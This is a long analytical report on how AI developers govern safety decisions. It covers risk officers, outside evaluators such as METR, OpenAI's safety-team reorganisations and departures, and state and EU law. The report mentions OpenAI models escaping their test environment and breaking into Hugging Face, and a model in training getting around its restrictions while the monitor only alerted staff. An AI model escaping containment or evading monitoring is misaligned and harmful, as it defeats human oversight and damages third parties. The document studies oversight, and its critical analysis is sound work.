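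The board wanted structural change partly because it expected that NASA's vigilance after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time". But structures can weaken too. NASA never gave its safety office the authority that the Challenger commission had recommended, and BP's safety function lost its direct reporting line to the chief executive within six years.

Near misses would be a fairer test than disasters, because they aren't selected for having ended badly. Foam had also come off the fuel tank and struck part of the shuttle Atlantis in October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch. NASA reviewed the incident, accepted a rationale for flying again that the head of the mission management team later called "lousy", and launched the next shuttle without a problem. A researcher could compare how dozens of organisations handled similar warnings, most of which did not lead to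 accidents, to see whether independent experts were more likely to insist on a proper answer.

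## What AI developers' rules and the law say about responsibility

At NASA and BP, the last person to hear a safety objection was also responsible for launches or profits. AI developers have mostly made the same choice in their safety frameworks, the published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from their models. The chief executive makes the final decision at OpenAI and shares it with one other officer at Anthropic. Google DeepMind leaves it to internal councils.

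### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any training or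 release that depends on it.

Amodei and the officer then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Passing on the comments is a useful protection because it lets directors read what the internal critics wrote, whereas the managers of Columbia's last flight heard three minutes of a 40-minute briefing. However, the directors usually read the comments after Amodei and the officer have decided.

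The exception is when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played "a major role".

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and decides how to interpret the policy. If the officer's approval is necessary, the officer has the authority to stop training or a release, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive. It also does not give the officer the kind of protection against dismissal that the GDPR gives a data protection officer.

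Anthropic's policy also does not require the officer to be independent of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) names Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as the officer. In October 2025, McCandlish had become the company's chief architect, a post that covers large-scale model training. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, became the officer in 2024 while he was chief science officer. Both men would understand the evidence better than almost any outsider, but they also had more reason than most to want the models to succeed.

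Other employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one option must be an executive who does not work under the officer. If the report is about the officer, it can go to a board member. The board also gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

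An employee who thinks a decision was reckless but followed the policy has no breach to report, though she could still comment on the draft if she saw it. Since July, Anthropic has promised to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance as before. Everyone else with that clearance gets a version with a few redactions. Anthropic made the change because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, it said. That is understandable, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that something is missing.

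Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. As with PwC's reports on Facebook, a company could pass this check even if its procedures overlooked the worst risk.

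Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accepted these reasons but thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Without a fixed rule, more depends on the judgement of Amodei and the officer.

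### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends precautions. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members. In 2025 the company said the group's chair would change every year, to combine experience with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it harder for a chair to become too close to the research teams, but a chair who will soon need another job at OpenAI may be reluctant to antagonize colleagues.

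The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024, when Sam Altman left it. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, this is the clearest authority to stop a release that anyone outside management has at any of the three companies. But the committee's members are in the same position as the directors Zhivitskaya interviewed, who got almost all their information from inside the firm.

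Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on several councils. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In the February 2025 version, one of Google's governance bodies had to accept the safety case before release. The framework's list of these bodies included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. A council can draw on more kinds of knowledge than a single officer, but if it makes a bad decision, it is harder to tell afterwards who was responsible.

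| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts | Internal safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, which write a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate | An internal council |
| Who can object | Staff who comment on the draft; any employee, if the company may have broken the policy | Safety Advisory Group; any employee, if the company may have broken the framework | Council members |
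| Who checks | Board and Trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Board's Safety and Security Committee | AGI Safety Council |
| Who outside management can stop a release | Board; also the Trust if the case relies on other developers' risks | Board and its committee | Nobody named in the framework |
| Who holds two posts | The officer, Sam McCandlish, became chief architect in 2025 | Advisory group members are company leaders | Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council and is chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council and is chief operating officer |

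All three companies rely on people with other senior jobs to judge safety. This helps close the expertise gap, but only Anthropic and OpenAI balance that reliance with a named body outside management.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores was supported with quotations and reasons.

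Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance, the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%, the largest gap of the four areas. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent ways to analyse AI risks.

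The median score was 0% for both a central risk function and an executive risk officer. Nvidia had the highest score for a central risk function, at 50%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three other companies got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit. OpenAI did relatively well on advisory committees, which fits its reliance on the Safety Advisory Group. Many frameworks left it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

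These scores measure what companies wrote down. A developer with an excellent central risk team could score 0% because its framework never mentioned the team, while another could score well for an office that has no influence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Kaplan held Anthropic's officer post alongside a research job, so the company's score for that post does not show that the officer was independent.

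Some of the scores are also out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared. They are still useful evidence that most developers had not publicly committed to a central risk function by the end of 2025.

### What the law requires

Europe's code of practice goes furthest towards independence, because it separates risk monitoring from research and product development. Under the code, developers should also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources would help a central team avoid the position of NASA's safety staff, who could not do their own analysis. One sign of a healthy risk culture listed in the code is that safety staff are independent enough to assess risks without bias.

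The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It places that duty on the company and doesn't give any safety officer a personal veto. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Under the European system, the strongest power to stop a dangerous model belongs to the European Commission, which can order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

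California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and make sure staff follow the rules. They must also explain how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not prescribe who should do any of this, so a developer whose chief executive made every safety decision alone could comply by describing that arrangement accurately and following it.

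A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write that they "may consider" a measure, since such wording is hard to violate. Meta made a similar argument about punishing firms that set themselves extra rules.

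SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An embedded safety specialist would probably qualify as easily as someone in a central unit. An engineer without those duties who noticed a danger might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter, which lets embedded staff raise concerns without going through their own managers.

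New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law more like California's. The amended law requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

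Neither state law requires risk assessors to be independent of the people who build the models, or gives a safety officer stop authority. Both help somewhat by making it easier to find out who is responsible, but they are vague enough about structure that developers could comply only symbolically.

### Internal audit and the shortage of reviewers

Schuett's proposals for a risk function and internal auditors who report to the board would go further than any of these laws. Of the three frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest to these proposals because it includes internal reviews and an annual outside check. But a yearly check on procedures is much narrower than the work of a permanent audit team that can examine anything.

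One objection is that few people outside the research teams could do the work. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. It also rules out anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, partner or housemate there. Both conditions are sensible, but together they exclude many people. Suppose 1,000 people could do the job, 800 work for AI developers, and half of the rest have a conflict of interest. That would leave 100 people for 12 companies, or about eight each.

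Recruiting from the research teams instead creates conflicts of interest. Internal auditors cannot vouch for work they recently ran, so a researcher who moved to the audit team could not audit the projects she knew best. She might also have friends on those projects or still own shares in the company.

The shortage is less serious for some kinds of audit. Checking whether staff ran every required test, or whether a summary for the board left out the worst result, takes patience and access more than machine learning expertise. Specialists could handle the technical parts one at a time. Anthropic's policy already lets it divide a Risk Report between several outside reviewers by expertise. But people who can judge whether a test measures the right danger will probably remain scarce, and the most serious mistakes may be in the choice of tests.

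### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has shown what an outside reader can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. The threshold in the company's policy is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

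"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a ninefold improvement overall. At twice the rate, it would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a rate of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

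Both versions could be honest, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. That uncertainty gives a lot of power to whoever decides which side of the threshold the company is on. A single figure just below a limit is much weaker evidence of a problem than the cluster of readings in Gujarat, but it is a good reason to ask someone else to look at the data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

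METR's separate study of the speed of Anthropic's research drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Brinsa reports that most of the team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

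It is not clear whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. The policy covers both expected and observed progress, and Anthropic's researchers were seeing new results every week. But METR gave the public a second opinion from people who had seen the private evidence, which no outside critic of the published report could have done.

METR did not use the unreleased models or ask to, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help its competitors move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as Anthropic's board has to trust the company's experts. METR judged the risks as of mid-July, but its review came out almost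 four months later, too late to affect any decision Anthropic had made in between.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

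The evaluators can now hear about a problem while people are still discussing it, instead of waiting for a report. Anthropic also has less control than before over what they publish. It could block publication of a review that came out later in October, which METR had agreed to do before the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had not used this power and that they had not changed any of their conclusions. For METR's November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

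Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

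Kaplan and Mikes's warning about risk managers who "go native" applies here too. An evaluator who eats lunch with Anthropic's researchers every day may come to share their view of which risks are serious. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to stay, even if Anthropic pays it no fee. An evaluator might soften a criticism to keep access that she believes will help prevent something worse later.

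METR's published work is some evidence against capture. METR criticised the February report and contradicted the August one on a question important to Anthropic. But these were its first reviews under close public attention, and its independence could weaken over time. Nobody outside the two organisations can see which criticisms METR decided not to make.

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require evaluators inside leading developers and let the government block risky training. Such a law would deal with the objection that Anthropic can withdraw its permission. But it would not settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, so they could face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

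The evaluators' influence would depend on how the government responded to their warnings. At present, METR can tell Anthropic that a training run looks dangerous and can publish its conclusions, but it has no authority to stop the run. Under Amodei's proposal, it could also warn officials who do have that authority, though they could still side with the company, as FAA managers sometimes did with Boeing.

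## Reports on how AI developers have moved their safety teams

AI developers name decision-makers in their safety frameworks, but they can also change who does the safety work and which managers those people report to. OpenAI has made such changes four or five times since 2024, depending on which account of the latest one is right. Its changes are the best documented because many current and former employees have talked to reporters or published their own explanations.

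| When | Team | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved it and moved the researchers to other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Policies to prepare the company and society for very capable AI | Closed it when its leader resigned |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Disbanded it and moved its seven staff to other teams |
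| July 2026 | All safety teams | Testing models and making them safer | Put them under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Divided the work among subject leads; whether the team still exists is disputed |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team researched a problem the company expected to face later and did not review current products. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, a large promise from a company whose main expense is computing.

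Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team almost immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the team he belonged to was "being split up and merged into other teams". Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

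Leike's complaint describes the period before OpenAI folded safety into research, though people often cite it as an argument against doing so. His team was separate, had a company co-founder as one of its leaders, and had a public promise of resources, but it still ran short of them. A separate team therefore doesn't guarantee its members the means to do their work, as NASA's safety staff also found. The pledge did let anyone inside the company compare the team's share of computing power with the promised 20%, which became much harder once the researchers had joined other teams.

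Many of OpenAI's safety staff left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April. He said the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. If normal turnover is 15% a year, about three of the 30 would have left in eight months, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the loss of about 14.

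Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and made his count from outside the company, although the article names eight of the people who left, besides Sutskever and Leike. He thought the people who left were "sort of individually giving up" but could not speak for all of them. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The research therefore continued after the team was split up, but with far fewer people.

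### From AGI Readiness to the July merger

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to increasingly strict limits on what he could publish. A different reporting line might not have helped him much, because he wanted fewer constraints than an employee has.

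OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, under Joshua Achiam. TNW calls it Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. A team of seven with that purpose probably did little of the technical work that Superalignment had done. Disbanding it in early 2026 may therefore have affected the safety of OpenAI's models less than the team's name suggests. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

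OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation was much bigger. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

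Glaese was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, so her promotion could have given a safety researcher more influence over how OpenAI builds its models. It also gave her more reason to care about how quickly OpenAI builds them. Outsiders can't tell from her title which effect matters more, and would learn more from how she responds the first time a safety test threatens a research deadline.

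### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

Later that month OpenAI divided its work on catastrophic risks, such as biological and cyber attacks, among subject leads. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this on August 18, telling TNW that the leads all reported to Jain.

TNW, which had repeated the Financial Times's account, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject, so they disagree mainly about whether the people doing it still form a team.

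Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI. He had joined from Anthropic in February and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is only one part of his old job. If he no longer oversees biological and cyber risks, Jain is the obvious person to oversee all of these risks together, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

The most serious risks may span more than one specialist's subject. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is slightly better than expected at planning a biological attack, and another finds that it is slightly better at breaking into laboratory computers. Each might reasonably judge the increase acceptable, while someone who saw both results might not. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could assess the results together, but only if the specialists' reports include results that neither of them found alarming.

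OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing who decides the specialists' pay and promotion, who combines their findings into one recommendation, and what happens if a research manager disagrees with them.

### The case for bringing safety into research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for the July merger. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that he wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development" so that safety staff would influence decisions earlier. Gizmodo reported that he also said safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter.

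Frequent releases are a good reason to involve safety staff early. Suppose a central team needs four weeks to review a model. The review takes up about 15% of a 26-week release cycle but two-thirds of a six-week one, and on the shorter cycle the engineers will have started on the next model before they hear what was wrong with the last. Safety staff who follow a model from the beginning can do much of their checking while it is still in training.

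Shorter cycles also make it harder for safety staff to object. A two-week delay is about 8% of a 26-week cycle but a third of a six-week one, so the manager responsible for the schedule has much more to lose from it. A safety specialist who answers to that manager will feel pressure not to ask for a delay. Chen's argument is a reason to involve safety staff from the start, but not to have their head report to a research executive. BP, for example, placed safety experts in its refineries, but they belonged to a separate function that reported to the chief executive.

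Two years earlier, soon after OpenAI split up Superalignment, several outside AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". This fits what privacy officers told Mulligan and Bamberger about the value of being a trusted insider. But the experts were unnamed, so readers can't judge how well they knew OpenAI or whether they had an interest in its success.

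The same article gave reasons for caution. The new structure seemed to put more power directly under the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had also announced a board committee on safety, but its first members were Altman and three other directors, who made up half of the board.

The experts' argument is strongest for researchers like those in Superalignment. People who invent methods for controlling AI need access to the newest models and want other researchers to use what they invent, so they gain a lot from working together. Preparedness, by contrast, judged whether a model was dangerous, and its findings could delay a release. TNW gave a reason to divide even that work: a central team can collect warnings that nobody acts on, and its assessors may be far from the engineers who understand the model. That is a real danger, though the company could also reduce it by requiring a named executive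 to answer each warning.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, the same month as the merger, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The timing alone does not show that one event caused the other.

The dates make that unlikely. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had happened earlier that week, according to Fortune (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that the trouble started earlier, and TNW reported that the models' breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. For most of that time, Heidecke was still head of safety systems and the Preparedness team still existed.

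The break-in therefore counts against the view that the older structure was working, because OpenAI had a named team for catastrophic risks and still failed to stop its own models in time. But it doesn't prove that the structure was at fault. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, and a mistake like that could happen under any reporting line.

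It is more plausible that the reorganisation affected how well the company responded. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" when the company found that its models had escaped. People whose managers are changing may not know whom to warn, or may assume that someone else has already given the warning. AI ethics workers interviewed by Ali, Christin and colleagues described a similar problem, in which reorganisations cut people off from colleagues whose help they needed.

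To find out whether this happened, an investigator would have to trace the warnings from person to person, as the Columbia board did, and establish who saw the first signs, whom they told, and whether that person could have stopped the tests. Fortune reported that OpenAI reviewed the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee had good reason to ask these questions, because the answers would show whether changing the reporting lines had solved the problem or moved it elsewhere.

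Multiple people at OpenAI told The Information that the episode had shocked and unsettled the company. If they were right, staff had failed to see how serious the risk was, rather than knowingly accepting it to meet a deadline. This suggests a lack of expertise at least as much as capture. However, some employees could have been worried for months without the people who were shocked hearing about it.

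### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made the most detailed public criticism of the company's pace. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

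Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. This method accepts that some things will go wrong. He argued that failures become bigger as models become more capable, and that eventually a company may not get the chance to fix one. He thought AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

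Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he thought the company could not be careful enough while it "sprints from one launch to the next". If he is right, moving safety staff from one manager to another will achieve little, because everyone in the company works to the same timetable.

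Robinson also said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of risk control in finance, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay. His point was that people who understand AI may know little about how other industries prevent accidents, whereas most of the debate about the expertise gap concerns reviewers who don't understand AI. In a company with thousands of employees, he might not have met the colleagues who had this experience, but someone who oversaw 12 safety reports should have come across them if they had much influence.

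The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers know a great deal about how a reactor can fail, whereas AI researchers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. Careful planning works best against dangers the planners have thought of. Robinson partly allowed for this by calling for new alignment research before anyone builds much stronger models. Waiting for that research would delay those models much more than extra checks would.

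In another of his examples, also reported by 爱范儿, a model in training got around its restrictions after OpenAI had tightened its security. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted employees. Safety then depended on whether the employees who received the alert could stop the model themselves or had to wait for a research manager to agree.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which gives the claim some support. A spokesperson also said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Even if all of this is true, Robinson could still object that the company was discovering its problems too late.

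Robinson was closely involved with the paperwork for a dozen launches, which makes him a valuable witness. But his job was to explain OpenAI's safety work to the public, so he may not have seen every argument about whether to release a model. Some online commenters also wanted people who resign on principle to disclose how much money they had made from their shares. The request is fair, but the money could also be a reason to trust them, since an employee who can afford to leave may find it easier to tell the truth.

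### Why so many safety staff left

By August 2026 Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal had all left OpenAI or were about to. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures and others since 2024 are not necessarily a judgment on the company. Aaronson, for example, was on a two-year leave from his university that was due to end in the summer of 2024, so his return would not have been a protest.

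Other departures had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left at about the same time as the safety leaders, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down because of her health. One person told Axios that the changes removed underperforming leaders and were long overdue. TNW cites a count of 12 executive departures during the year. If executives were leaving every part of the company, the loss of several from safety is weaker evidence that OpenAI had turned against safety.

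The planned share sale gives OpenAI a commercial reason to simplify its structure and release products quickly, but it does not show that OpenAI moved its safety teams for that reason. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to speed up launches and inventing a justification afterwards. Chen's explanation and the commercial one could both be true, because a company rushing to release products has more trouble coordinating its safety work.

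Altman gave a more personal explanation for the earlier departures, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is unusually good evidence because he had little to gain from saying it. It also matters for release decisions, which Altman has the authority to make or delegate, because even a safety team with excellent access to him would have to persuade someone who doesn't share its outlook.

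Three more safety researchers left on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Achiam, who had already left, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he argued that the kind of information they were accused of mishandling mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not made that clear.

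A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but OpenAI may have applied its rules more strictly to employees who had criticised it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and many of the researchers' colleagues may not be able to either. Those colleagues could reasonably become more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator or a board member. An independent safety function would need a clear rule about what its staff may disclose and to whom.

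OpenAI's frequent reorganisations may have done some harm, whichever structure was best. Five reorganisations between May 2024 and July 2026 would be about one every five months, and Scandinaro had run Preparedness for only about five months when his job changed. High turnover weakened privacy work at many of the companies Waldman studied.

### Microsoft, Meta and other developers

Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide policy and reviews sensitive uses of AI, and responsible-AI champions in its divisions, who advise the product teams. Until 2023 it also had an ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers turn the company's principles into product features. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in the company in October 2022, and in March 2023 it laid off the last seven or so while cutting 10,000 jobs.

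Microsoft kept its central office and continued its responsible AI work after closing the ethics and society team. In May 2024 it said that more than 400 people in the company were working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. But the closed team had helped engineers apply the rules that the office wrote. Horstmann and colleagues found that requirements can easily get lost between the person who writes them and the person who writes the code. Microsoft's champions would now have to help engineers apply the rules, and how well they could do so depends on how much time and support their divisions gave them.

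In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, sending most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. By March 2026 it also had the expanded risk review that Protti described, so it had both specialists inside the product group and a central review process. The specialists in the product group could raise problems early, but the group's main purpose was to ship products.

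Google DeepMind instead combined several groups of safety researchers into one AI Safety and Alignment organisation within the laboratory in February 2024. Anthropic hired Leike in May 2024, shortly after he left OpenAI, to lead a research team working on much the same problem as Superalignment. Both developers kept these specialists close to the people building the models. Researchers in a dedicated safety group have colleagues who share their priorities, but being in the group doesn't give them a say in whether the company releases a model.

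## Release decisions at AI developers

A few decisions by AI developers are documented well enough to show whether an internal objection or safety review changed anything. In three, between 2022 and 2025, a company went ahead without a review, after a hurried one, or despite its own testers' doubts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back.

### A test that skipped the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some of the results came from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the board had not yet reviewed.

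Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, described Microsoft's Bing test to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). He also said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch after people reported that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had included an early GPT-4 and that the safety board had approved the test only afterwards.

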